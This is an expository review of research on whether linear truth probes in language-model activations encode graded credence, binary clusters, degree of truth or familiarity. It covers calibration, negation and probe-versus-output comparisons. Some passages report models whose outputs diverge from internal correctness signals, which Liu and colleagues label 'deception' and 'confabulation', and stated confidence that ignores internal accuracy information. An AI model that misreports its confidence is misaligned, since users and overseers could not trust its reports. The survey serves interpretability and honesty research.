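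Linguists call words such as "probably" probability operators because they express degrees of certainty. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) gives the example of a financial system that treats "the market will probably recover" as "the market will certainly recover". That system ignores the hedge, but a truth probe could overreact to it. The probe's training statements are usually unhedged, so a hedging word might shift a sentence along the direction just by making it sound tentative. Comparing "The ball will probably be red" with "The ball will probably be blue" controls for this because both sentences contain the same hedge.

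### Dice, coins and forecasts

In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for known probabilities in a model's activations. They asked Gemma-2-9B questions such as "What is the probability of rolling a 5 on a 6-sided die?", and the complementary question about rolling any other number. They recorded the final-layer activation at the last token of each question.

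Zhu and colleagues trained one small neural network to compress each activation into ten numbers and another to rebuild the activation from them. The training also required that reversing the sign of the first number change the rebuilt activation into the one for the complementary question. Log odds also change sign between an event and its complement, so they interpreted the first number as log odds and converted it to a probability. The training did not use the correct probabilities or the model's own answers.

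On 480 questions about new combinations of dice, the recovered probabilities and the ones the model stated in words both had a correlation of 0.73 with the correct probabilities. But the recovered probabilities were more coherent. Their sum for an event and its complement differed from 1 by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.14 for the stated probabilities.

This shows that the activations contain graded information about chance, but it doesn't establish that the information lies along a straight direction, because the compressing network is nonlinear. It also doesn't establish a log-odds scale. The difference between a probability and 0.5 also changes sign when an event is replaced by its complement, so a code linear in probability meets the sign-reversal requirement equally well.

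Zhu and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe to predict the log odds of the correct probabilities. It was almost perfect on the training questions, but on the new questions its correlation with the correct probabilities was −0.13. This failure is weak evidence against a linear code, because the probe had 3,584 weights and only 3,456 training questions, including the complements. It could therefore fit them all without capturing a pattern that holds for new questions.

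The questions also differ from the statements used in truth probing because they ask for a probability. The researchers recorded the activation just before the model answered, and the recovered probabilities had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated ones, so the method may largely detect the number the model is about to give. A statement such as "The die will land on 5" would be a different test because it doesn't ask for a probability.

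A model may not have a single credence to find. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave models information about a biased coin either as a record of tosses or in words, for instance as a reported probability of heads. They then measured the probability the models gave to heads as the next item in the sequence, and the models' estimates of how many of the next hundred tosses would land heads.

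In Llama-3.1-8B, the next-item probability followed the share of heads in a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, where a slope of 1 means that both changed by the same amount. It followed a reported probability with a slope of only 0.01. The estimates that models gave when asked showed the reverse pattern. In the three smallest models, their slopes were mostly between 0.5 and 1 for information given in words, but between 0.02 and 0.32 for the record. An ideal reasoner's next-item probability and estimate would be the same. Even if a truth probe placed "The next toss will land heads" near the midpoint after a report of 90% heads, the model might still use the report when asked for an estimate.

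Forecasting questions are another source of uncertain claims, but the probes in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* estimate whether a forecast is correct rather than whether a claim is true. If a model is 90% confident that a bill will not pass and forecasts "no", a correctness probe should give the forecast a score of 0.9, while a truth probe applied to "The bill will pass" should give 0.1.

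None of these experiments projects a claim with a known probability onto a truth direction. A direct test could use the urn and vary the number of red balls among a hundred. If position encodes log odds, "The ball will be red" should lie at the midpoint with 50 red balls, and about twice as far from the midpoint with 99 as with 90. Under the two-cluster hypothesis, the claim should jump from one cluster to the other, probably near 50. If distance from the midpoint tracks familiarity, it should stay roughly the same throughout, because the words hardly change. Repeating the test with "The ball will be blue" would show whether position depends on the probability or just on the size of the number in the prompt.

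A jump would not rule out graded probabilities, because the model might store them elsewhere in the activation. The graded beliefs in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, for example, did not depend on a truth direction.

### Sentences with one false part

For partly true claims, the main alternative to graded confidence is that position encodes how close a claim is to being true. The two hypotheses' predictions differ most for claims whose truth value the model has learned.

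| Claim | Graded credence | Two clusters | Degree of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" | Far out on the false side | In the false cluster | Near the midpoint |
| "The Berlin Wall fell in 1988" (it fell in 1989) | Far out on the false side if the model is sure of the year | In the false cluster | Much nearer the true side than "1888" |
| "A man who is 178 cm tall is tall" | Depends on how sure the model is that "tall" applies | In either cluster | Near the midpoint |
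| A political claim that fact-checkers rate "half true" | Depends on what is wrong with the claim | In either cluster | Near the midpoint |

If distance tracks familiarity instead, each claim should lie about as far out as other claims on equally familiar subjects, however true it is.

The first claim in the table joins a true statement to a false one with "and", so it is certainly false even though half of it is true. Truth-probe studies often include such sentences. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". All four kinds of probe ranked true sentences above false ones more often than chance, and they did better with "and" than with "or" on three topics.

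These results cannot show where sentences with one true and one false part lie, because the AUROC would be perfect even if the model just averaged the two parts. If a true part counts as +1 and a false part as −1, sentences with two true parts average +1, those with one average 0, and those with none average −1. With "and", the true sentences are all at +1 and the false ones are at 0 or −1. With "or", the true sentences are at 0 or +1 and the false ones are all at −1. In both cases every true sentence lies above every false one, so the AUROC is 1 even though the model treats "and" and "or" the same.

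A high AUROC rules out the possibility that a probe usually ranks conjunctions with one false part among the true ones. If the two parts are independent and equally likely to be true, and half of the conjunctions are true, then each part is true with probability of about 0.71. About 83% of the false conjunctions then have exactly one false part, so a probe that ranked these with the true ones would have a low AUROC.

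Researchers could distinguish averaging from credence by comparing "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" with "Paris is in France or Rome is in Spain". Each sentence has one true part and one false part, so the two would fall at the same point on an axis that averages the truth of the parts, but at opposite ends of an axis that tracks credence in the whole sentence.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) reported AUROC and also plotted individual conjunctions. At layer 25 of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, true and false conjunctions formed clearly separate clusters. The plots mark sentences only as true or false, so they don't show whether conjunctions with one false part lie closer to the true cluster than those with two.

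Results were very different for counting claims, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. A probe trained on such claims had an AUROC of 0.82, but the true and false claims were almost indistinguishable in the plot. If the model cannot count the cities in the time available, it should have intermediate credence, and positions near the midpoint would be correct. But the overlap could equally mean that the model places each claim firmly on one side, often the wrong one. Or the model may store the count somewhere other than the probed direction.

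### Near misses in numbers and dates

Poulis and colleagues also tested arithmetic, using false equations whose answers were off by 1 to 10. Both "37 + 15 = 53" and "37 + 15 = 62" would therefore count as false. For equations with one operation, a probe at layer 25 separated correct answers from wrong ones. The same probe ranked true claims about cities above false ones, with an average AUROC of 0.96 over single facts, negations and conjunctions. So the direction that distinguishes near misses from correct answers also helps detect ordinary factual errors.

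The AUROC combines errors of every size, so it does not show whether equations that are wrong by 1 fall closer to the true side than equations that are wrong by 10. If they do, the axis might measure closeness to the truth, or the model might calculate only roughly, in which case it should give near misses more credence.

If the model's estimate of 37 + 15 followed a bell curve centred on 52 with a standard deviation of 2, the model would give 52 a probability of about 20%, 53 about 18%, and 62 less than one in a million. On a log-odds axis, "37 + 15 = 53" would then lie very close to the correct equation and far from "37 + 15 = 62", even though position would represent only credence. The equations with 52 and 53 would both be on the false side of the midpoint, because each has a probability below one half.

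Sums that the model always gets right can distinguish the two explanations. Its credence in 53 should be almost as low as its credence in 62, so any remaining effect of the size of the error would favour the degree-of-truth explanation. Credences very close to 0 can still differ in log odds, so the comparison is cleaner if the model gives both wrong answers negligible probability. The same control applies to dates. A model that has learned only roughly when the Berlin Wall fell might give considerable credence to 1988, but one that reliably answers "1989" should not.

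### Borderline cases and "half true" ratings

When a claim contains a vague word, more information may not settle whether it is true. Someone can know a man's height to the millimetre and still hesitate to call him tall. Philosophers interpret this hesitation differently. On one view, "tall" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, so an intermediate credence is appropriate. On another, the claim that he is tall is true to an intermediate degree.

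Truth-probe datasets tend to avoid claims that are partly true or of intermediate likelihood. A simple test would take a claim that a person of a given height is tall and vary the height from 150 to 210 centimetres, one centimetre at a time. Both graded credence and degree of truth predict a smooth rise, while the two-cluster hypothesis predicts a jump. Researchers would have to examine each wording separately, because averaging jumps at different heights would produce a smooth curve.

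A contradiction could distinguish graded credence from degree of truth. Under the rules of probability, "He is tall and he is not tall" should have a credence of 0 whatever the man's height. In a common logic of degrees, a conjunction is as true as its less true part, and the negation of a claim with degree d has degree 1 − d. If a man is tall to degree 0.5, the contradiction is therefore also true to degree 0.5. If position encodes this degree of truth, the contradiction should lie closer to the midpoint for borderline heights than for extreme ones.

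Claims that fact-checkers rate as partly true are readily available, but the ratings combine several kinds of defect. A claim may be rated "half true" because one of its two figures is wrong, because it exaggerates a number, or because it is accurate but leaves out something important. On a credence axis, an accurate but misleading sentence should be at the true end and a sentence with one false figure at the false end.

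Political claims can also be obscure, so a model might place one near the midpoint because it hasn't learned the relevant facts. A study that used these ratings would need to sort the claims by what is wrong with them and check separately whether the model has learned the facts. Without both steps, an intermediate average could reflect graded credence, a split between two clusters, or degree of truth.

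### A comparison with grammaticality

Linguists face a similar problem with sentences that sound partly acceptable. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) recounts experiments with human raters indicating that acceptability comes in degrees, unlike a property such as being an odd number. Researchers can therefore ask whether a direction trained on two labels reproduces a known scale.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. In six models, the probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical test sentences better than text probability did. Individual sentences' scores separated the two labels fairly well, but Wang and colleagues plotted them after applying the logistic function, which can itself push scores towards 0 and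 1. The probes were worse than text probability at separating plausible from implausible sentences.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used difference-of-means probes in 25 models. Probes trained on one kind of grammatical error succeeded on 56% of grammatical tests on average, but on only 11% of tests of other properties, including truth and the plausibility of events. Probes trained on those other properties succeeded on grammatical tests about as rarely. A graded result for one property of sentences is therefore a poor guide to where sentences fall along the direction for another property.

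Both studies label each sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical, so neither shows whether distance from the boundary follows people's ratings. Testing this would require comparing sentences with the same label, for example to see whether slightly ungrammatical sentences lie closer to the boundary than badly ungrammatical ones. For truth, the equivalent test would compare false claims that the model rejects with different degrees of confidence, because any axis that separates true claims from false ones can correlate with confidence through that separation alone.

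## Probe scores compared with the model's own uncertainty

To compare false claims that a model rejects confidently with those it rejects less confidently, researchers need a measure of confidence that does not come from the probe. The usual measures are agreement between repeated answers, the probability the model gives to "true" when asked about a claim, and the confidence it states in words. If position encodes graded credence, projections should move towards the midpoint as these measures approach even odds. Most studies have instead compared probe scores with the correctness of answers.

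### Measures of a model's uncertainty

A language model draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time. If it names Canberra as the capital of Australia in 14 of 20 samples and Sydney in the other 6, these frequencies suggest a credence of 0.7 in "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and 0.3 in the same claim about Sydney. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of the samples. Here it is 0.88 bits, which measures uncertainty about the question as a whole rather than confidence in either claim.

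Agreement depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the draws are. If each answer is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so with two possible answers, a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84. At temperature 0, the model always gives the more probable answer. Agreement is also a poor way to distinguish between probabilities close to 1. A model that gives an answer with probability 0.97 has a 54% chance of giving it in all 20 samples, and the answer then looks as secure as one with probability 0.9999. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) found that models' perfectly consistent answers to factual questions could quickly collapse under mild interference from the context.

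Researchers measure the probability a model assigns to "true" by asking it whether a claim is true and looking at the probabilities of the next token. In an example from *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), a model asked "Is Sting a police officer?" gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20. Excluding all other continuations gives "yes" a probability of 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78. This figure measures how likely the model is to continue one particular prompt with "yes" rather than "no", so a general bias towards "yes" would shift it for every claim.

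Stated confidence is the percentage a model writes when asked how sure it is. These percentages tend to cluster near the top of the range regardless of the model's accuracy, and in some models they carry almost no information. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance (AUROC 0.50) on trivia, birth years, city locations and Olympic medals. If a projection failed to follow a measure like this, that would be weak evidence against graded credence.

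None of these measures is the model's credence by definition. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) propose a new account of what credence could be in a language model, because norms about the strength of belief make no sense without one. A credence should at least stay the same when the question is reworded and change when the meaning of the answer changes. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that common methods for estimating confidence often fail one of these requirements, even when they do well on standard tests. A convincing comparison would therefore use more than one measure and several wordings of each claim.

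### Why accuracy is not a substitute

The most common test of probe scores compares them with whether the answers are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the scores into bins and averages the gap between the mean score and the share of correct answers in each bin. The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the score and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A probe that gives every answer a score of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25.

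As with Platt scaling, a score can match the frequency of correct answers without matching the model's credence. If a model is 95% confident in a set of answers but only 60% of them are right, a probe score equal to its credence would have an ECE of 0.35. So when a model is overconfident, a well-calibrated probe score is a reason to doubt that the score matches the model's credence.

Calibration is also a weak requirement. Matta, Naphade and Zou object in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* that trivially incoherent estimators can meet it and that it depends on the choice of test questions. For example, an estimator that gives 0.7 to every statement is perfectly calibrated on a set in which 70% are true. But it would also give 0.7 to each statement's negation, when the two probabilities should sum to 1, and its calibration error would be 0.2 on a set in which half the statements are true.

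### Separation without gradation

A high AUROC doesn't measure gradation within either group. The table shows six claims, the model's credence in each, and their positions along two imaginary truth directions, one graded and one two-cluster. Positions along the graded direction are the log odds of the credences. Positions along the two-cluster direction depend on the label and on scatter unrelated to credence.

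| Claim | Label | Model's credence | Graded direction | Two-cluster direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | 0.90 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| B | True | 0.75 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| C | True | 0.60 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| D | False | 0.40 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| E | False | 0.25 | −1.1 | −2.2 |
| F | False | 0.10 | −2.2 | −1.9 |

Both directions have an AUROC of 1 because every true claim scores higher than every false one. Reversing the order of the true claims along either direction would leave the AUROC at 1.

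A correlation over all the claims is nearly as misleading. Along the two-cluster direction, the correlation between position and credence is 0.90, although it is zero among the true claims and zero among the false ones. The reason is that the covariance between a position z and a credence c has two parts:

Cov(z, c) = E[Cov(z, c | label)] + Cov(E[z | label], E[c | label])

The first part is the average covariance inside the groups, and only this part is relevant to graded credence. The second part comes from the distance between the groups' averages. The parts are 0 and 0.5 for the two-cluster direction. They are 0.09 and 0.31 for the graded direction, so even there most of the covariance comes from the distance between the groups.

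Testing whether probe scores track confidence among true statements alone, or among false statements alone, requires a measure that varies within each group, such as agreement between the model's sampled answers. Calibration cannot be used because it compares scores with the share of statements that are true, and among true statements that share is 100% at every score.

Splitting the statements by label is still not enough, because models accept some false statements. For example, a model might accept a fifth of the false statements in a set, with a credence of 0.9, and reject the rest, with a credence of 0.1. If the accepted ones all lie at +2 and the rejected ones at −2, position and credence correlate perfectly among the false statements, even though position takes only two values. The comparison should therefore be made separately among the false statements that the model rejects and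 the true statements that it accepts, as determined by its own answers. As in the histogram test, the statements also need to cover a wide range of credences, or measurement error will obscure the differences. With 20 samples, an agreement of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.11.

### Uncertain probes and confident answers

Liu and colleagues compared linear probes with the models' own answers in two early language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used yes-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong answer (SciQ), and true and false assertions written by crowdworkers (CREAK). For each dataset, they trained a probe on the last layer's activations to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They got the model's own answer with a query, which takes whichever answer the model gives more probability.

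| Accuracy | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, query | 61.8% | 76.1% | 51.1% |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-J, query | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |

The probe was always more accurate than the model, but in many cases much of its advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers rather than from being confidently right where the model was wrong. Better calibration can raise accuracy. For example, if the model gives about 90% to an answer on each of a hundred questions but is right on only 45, a probe that slightly favors the opposite answer each time, with scores near 0.55, gets 55 right.

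Liu and colleagues call this pattern, in which the query is confidently wrong while the probe is unsure, "confabulation". They use "deception", without implying intent, for cases in which the probe is confidently right and the query confidently wrong. Such cases were rare except on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Confabulation was common, but nearly every dataset also had many questions on which the probe was unsure while the query gave a high probability to the correct answer. Averaging the probe and query outputs, with weights chosen on 500 validation examples, raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%.

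The probe and the query thus disagreed about which questions were uncertain. This is evidence against reading the probe score as the credence behind the models' answers, but the probe may have detected some other credence in the models. The comparison is also uneven, because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples and the query on none. When Liu and colleagues also trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, its queries scored 6.9 percentage points higher than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0 points higher on CREAK, but 1.7 points lower on BoolQ. Their calibration curves show a graded relation between probe score and actual accuracy, rather than the models' own uncertainty, with correct and incorrect answers pooled.

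### Common misconceptions

Probe scores differ more from a model's own probabilities on popular misconceptions, because models often give misconceptions a high probability. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. The probes' AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.97 across 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. In the four models for which they tabulate the comparison, the probability of "true" had an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.64, and semantic entropy had one of 0.55 to 0.60.

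In Qwen2-7B, the two measures performed about equally well on three other datasets of ordinary questions. The probability of "true" had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, and a classifier based on distance from the two group averages had 0.91 to 0.97. Both measures separate the groups well, but they may still rank the claims within a group differently or make different mistakes.

On misconceptions, a probe with a high AUROC must differ from the model's output probabilities, since those favour the wrong answers. The model might represent a more accurate credence internally without using it in its output, or the probe might have learned from its labels how popular misconceptions differ from the corrections in TruthfulQA. The second explanation is hard to rule out because probes trained on TruthfulQA alone had an average AUROC of only 0.39 to 0.66 on the other three datasets. Training on several datasets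 helped considerably in the larger models, so the datasets may share a signal that training on TruthfulQA alone does not isolate.

Cho and colleagues use "confidence" for the internal representation of correctness, and score it from an activation's distances to the average correct and average incorrect answer. Their formula is equivalent to

σ(distance to the incorrect average − distance to the correct average)

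where σ is the logistic function. On the line through the two averages, this difference stops growing once a statement is past either of them. A claim twice as far out as the average correct answer therefore gets the same score as the average one. Whatever gradation exists at the ends of the axis, the score hides it even before the logistic function saturates.

They also found that representing each group by two or three averages instead of one made classification worse by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points, and concluded that each group forms a single cluster. A single cluster fits both hypotheses, because credences that vary smoothly around a typical value would also form one. A high AUROC also doesn't imply a visible gap between the groups. If both follow bell curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.92 puts their averages about two standard deviations apart, and the combined distribution has only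 one peak. Six of the 11 models had an AUROC of 0.92 or lower. The study treats correctness as binary throughout and reports separation between the groups, but no graded relation within either group.

### Scoring twenty answers to the same question

Bao and colleagues came close to a within-group test when they applied their probes, trained on simple factual statements, to 20 answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to each trivia question at temperature 1. They also tested the probes on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, where these probes generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. This makes it less likely that the scores depend on quirks of one dataset.

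On MMLU, the probes mainly scored the final answer, not the reliability of the surrounding text. Putting five worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect on their performance whether all five answers were correct or the last three were wrong.

Of the trivia answers, 55.3% were correct. The support vector machine probe gave 80.3% of the answers a score above 0.5, and 64.1% of those were correct. The probe therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. About 20% of the answers it rejected were correct. The score is therefore useful as a filter, and its calibration on trivia was reasonably good. However, Bao and colleagues evaluated it against the correct answers and did not compare it with the model's own uncertainty.

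The 20 samples would allow that comparison. One could count how often the model gave each answer and check whether frequent answers have higher projections than rare ones, separately among correct and incorrect answers. If "Sydney" is the wrong answer to two questions, and the model gives it in 18 of 20 samples for the first and 2 of 20 for the second, graded credence predicts a higher projection for the first. Bao and colleagues report only how well the probes separate correct from incorrect answers and how well calibrated they are over both groups combined.

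### Predicting success before the model answers

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues looked for signs of confidence before a model answered. They recorded the activation at the last token of each question, let the model answer at temperature 0, and fitted a difference-of-means probe to the questions it got right and wrong. They used the plain projection onto the resulting correctness direction instead of a probe score.

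They trained the direction on trivia questions in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It transferred to questions about which country a city is in, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.88, and to questions about people's birth years, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.83. On GSM8K, which consists of mathematical word problems, it was little or no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60. On trivia, a classifier that used only a text embedding of the question, and nothing from inside the model, did better than the direction in five of the six models. Much of a model's success is therefore predictable from the question alone, so the direction could partly reflect how hard that kind of question is.

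Some models replied "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer in a set format. The questions that got this reply lay at the negative extreme of the axis, beyond those the models attempted and got wrong, rather than in the middle, where one might expect them.

This would be puzzling on a truth axis but makes sense on a correctness axis. Someone who has no idea when a person was born will almost certainly name the wrong year, so complete ignorance belongs at the "will be wrong" end. On a truth axis, someone equally ignorant should give the claim "She was born in 1840" a credence based on how many years are plausible. The midpoints of the two axes therefore mean different things, and a result for one axis does not carry over to the other.

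The position of the "I don't know" replies is limited evidence of gradation within the incorrect group, because the researchers counted these replies as incorrect when they computed the direction, which pulls the direction towards them. The replies could also form a separate cluster instead of one end of a continuum.

In Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest projections were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and those with the lowest were the birth years of the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith. One wrong answer with a high projection was 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. These examples suggest an order within the correct answers and within the wrong ones, but they are only the extremes, and fame could explain them as well as confidence could. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues acknowledge that one answer per question, marked right or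 wrong, cannot represent how much a model's answers vary.

### A graded target

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, went further and trained a probe on a graded quantity. They had each model answer every question 50 times, then used ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, to predict the share of correct answers. They took the activations from the end of the prompt, which asked for an answer and did not mention confidence. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, the projections correlated at 0.80 with the share correct, and the average projections for correct and incorrect answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart.

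These two figures allow a rough check on whether separation alone could explain the correlation. If two equal groups are 1.88 standard deviations apart, position correlates with the label at

1.88 / √(1.88² + 4) = 0.68

and unequal groups would give less. If position carried no information beyond the label, its correlation with the share correct could not exceed this. The reported 0.80 is higher, which points towards gradation.

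The check is not decisive. When a model's answers to a question vary, whether a particular answer is correct is partly luck, so the measured distance between the correct and incorrect groups is smaller than the distance between questions the model can and cannot answer. Miao and Ungar also sorted the shares into bins, which can raise a correlation. The relation was weaker in a separate analysis with activations reduced to 200 dimensions, where the accuracy directions alone explained only 17% to 28% of the variation in accuracy. Miao and Ungar do not report the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers, so even this study, the best equipped to answer the within-group question, leaves it open.

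The share of correct answers is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times and a model that gives 50 different wrong answers both score 0, although the first appears certain and the second very uncertain. A probe fitted to this target learns to give both cases similar scores, whereas the model's credence that its answer is right should differ between them.

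For their other main result, Miao and Ungar trained a second probe to predict the percentage the model would state when asked only for a confidence rating. Its weights were nearly perpendicular to those of the accuracy probe, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. Probes with perpendicular weights can still give related readings, because activations can vary along both directions together, but further tests also found little overlap. After the researchers removed ten accuracy directions from the activations, a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power.

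The relation between the confidence and accuracy directions also depended on the prompt. One new direction was the average activation at high stated confidence minus the average at low stated confidence, and the other was the same difference for high and low accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two directions rose to 0.26. When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so activations that went with higher stated confidence tended to go with lower accuracy.

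Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a good internal estimate of its accuracy but fails to express it. The geometry supports only the weaker claim that the two probes measure different things. Kumaran's probes for correctness and commitment were also nearly perpendicular. Like the forecasting probe, the accuracy probe could be picking up signs of difficulty that the model does not use to judge its own answers. An accuracy direction is therefore a doubtful proxy for the model's credence, even if it predicts success well.

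### Coherence between related claims

Comparing a probe's scores for related claims requires no outside measure of confidence. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria to linear probes on whole activations and on single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probe directions reliably changed their behaviour. Training on varied data gave directions that were consistent across topics. Coherence, which they measured with calibrated probes and by applying probes across datasets, was only moderate.

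The probe scores are only moderately coherent, which is a problem for reading them as credences. If a claim scores 0.9 and its negation 0.3, at least one score is not the model's credence, assuming the model's credences are coherent. Calibration does not prevent this, because each score can match the frequency of true labels in its own set even when the two scores sum to 1.2. Moderate coherence is less of a problem for reading the scores as evidence of on/off belief. A probe can meet all four criteria for on/off belief just by separating true from false statements, so meeting them does not show graded confidence within either group.

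High coherence would not show that the scores encode graded confidence either, since most pairs may score close to 0 and 1. Suppose that 90% of the claims in a test have scores such as 0.98, with 0.02 for the negation, and that for the other 10% the two scores add up to 0.4 more or less than 1. The average error is only 0.04, even though the scores are far from coherent for the claims about which the model might be unsure. A more informative test would report coherence only for claims with intermediate scores. It would also check whether a claim that scores 0.7 has a negation that scores near 0.3, and whether the model gives the corresponding answer in about 70% of samples.

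## Familiarity, text probability, salience and vector length as rival explanations

If projections moved towards the midpoint as a model's sampled answers became less consistent, even among true statements, this would favour graded credence over two clusters. But confidence might still not be the cause. Models answer more consistently about famous subjects, and sentences about them also tend to be more probable as text and may produce longer activation vectors. To show that position measures confidence, researchers have to vary these other quantities while holding confidence constant.

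### Text probability

A language model's activations contain a lot of information about how probable a text is, and true sentences are often more probable than false ones. For example, "France" is far more likely than "Japan" to follow "The city of Paris is in". A probe could therefore separate many true sentences from false ones by probability alone.

Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth value and its log probability was 0.85 for city statements and 0.95 for Spanish translations. Truth therefore accounts for about 90% of the variation in log probability among the translations, which makes them almost useless for telling the two apart. Adding "not" reverses the correlation, to −0.63 for city statements and −0.89 for translations, because the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not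 in".

A control dataset called "likely" contains 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text, each ending with either the most probable or the 100th most probable next token according to LLaMA-13B. A probe trained to tell these endings apart detects text probability. It classified the Spanish translations accurately but did worse than chance on some datasets in which true statements are less probable than false ones. Truth probes that succeed on both kinds of dataset must therefore detect something other than text probability.

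This control addresses only which side of the midpoint a statement falls on. Text probability could still affect distance from the midpoint, so that more probable true statements lie farther out than less probable ones.

The "likely" direction also steered the model surprisingly well. Marks and Tegmark scored steering on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from the "likely" dataset scored 0.70 for turning false statements into true ones and 0.54 for the reverse. The direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 and 0.97. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the "likely" direction did well because they steered on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide. Steering on affirmative sentences is therefore weak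 evidence that a direction represents truth.

Comparing several answers to the same question controls for differences in subject. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models. They trained a linear probe on other questions to predict whether an answer was correct, then counted how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. The probe did better than every score based on the models' output probabilities, with an average relative advantage of 40%. The advantage was 57% in Gemma and 14% in Llama.

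On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Familiarity with the subject cannot explain this ranking, though familiarity with the answer might. If the probe score does reflect credence, it is an odd kind, because the model's high credence in the correct answer has almost no influence on what it writes.

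### How "not" changes the truth direction

Negation also changes the direction along which true and false statements separate. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that the activations of simple true and false statements separate within a plane, which they described with two directions. Along the general truth direction, t_G, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity direction, t_P, true statements lie on one side if affirmative and on the other if negated.

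Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

x ≈ μ_p + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ_p is the average activation for statements of that polarity. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, while one trained only on negated statements points along t_G − t_P. If t_P is long enough, a probe trained on one kind will fail on the other.

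*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reproduced this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked a false negated statement above a true one about 92% of the time. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415. If those two directions are equally long, t_P is about one and a half times as long as t_G, and a probe trained on affirmative statements reflects polarity more than general truth.

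τp is positive for "Paris is in France" (true and affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false and negated), and negative for "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". Position along the polarity direction t_P therefore depends on whether the two names belong together, not on whether the sentence is true, so t_P might represent this association. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models may have a feature of this kind, which they call "close association". Text probability follows the same pattern.

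Because two names can be more or less strongly associated, a direction trained on affirmative statements could produce a smooth range of positions even if the model sorted truth into just two clusters. Evidence for graded truth should come from the general direction, or from a method that removes the polarity part. Even the general direction may not hold everywhere, since Poulis and colleagues found further limits on how widely truth directions apply.

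### Familiarity

A model can recognise a name without knowing much about its bearer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured both in four models from the Polish Bielik family. The questions asked about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names of each kind in each category. Before the model began its answer, a linear probe separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. A measure of activation concentration also separated famous names from obscure real ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.96, so the signal did not depend only on made-up spellings.

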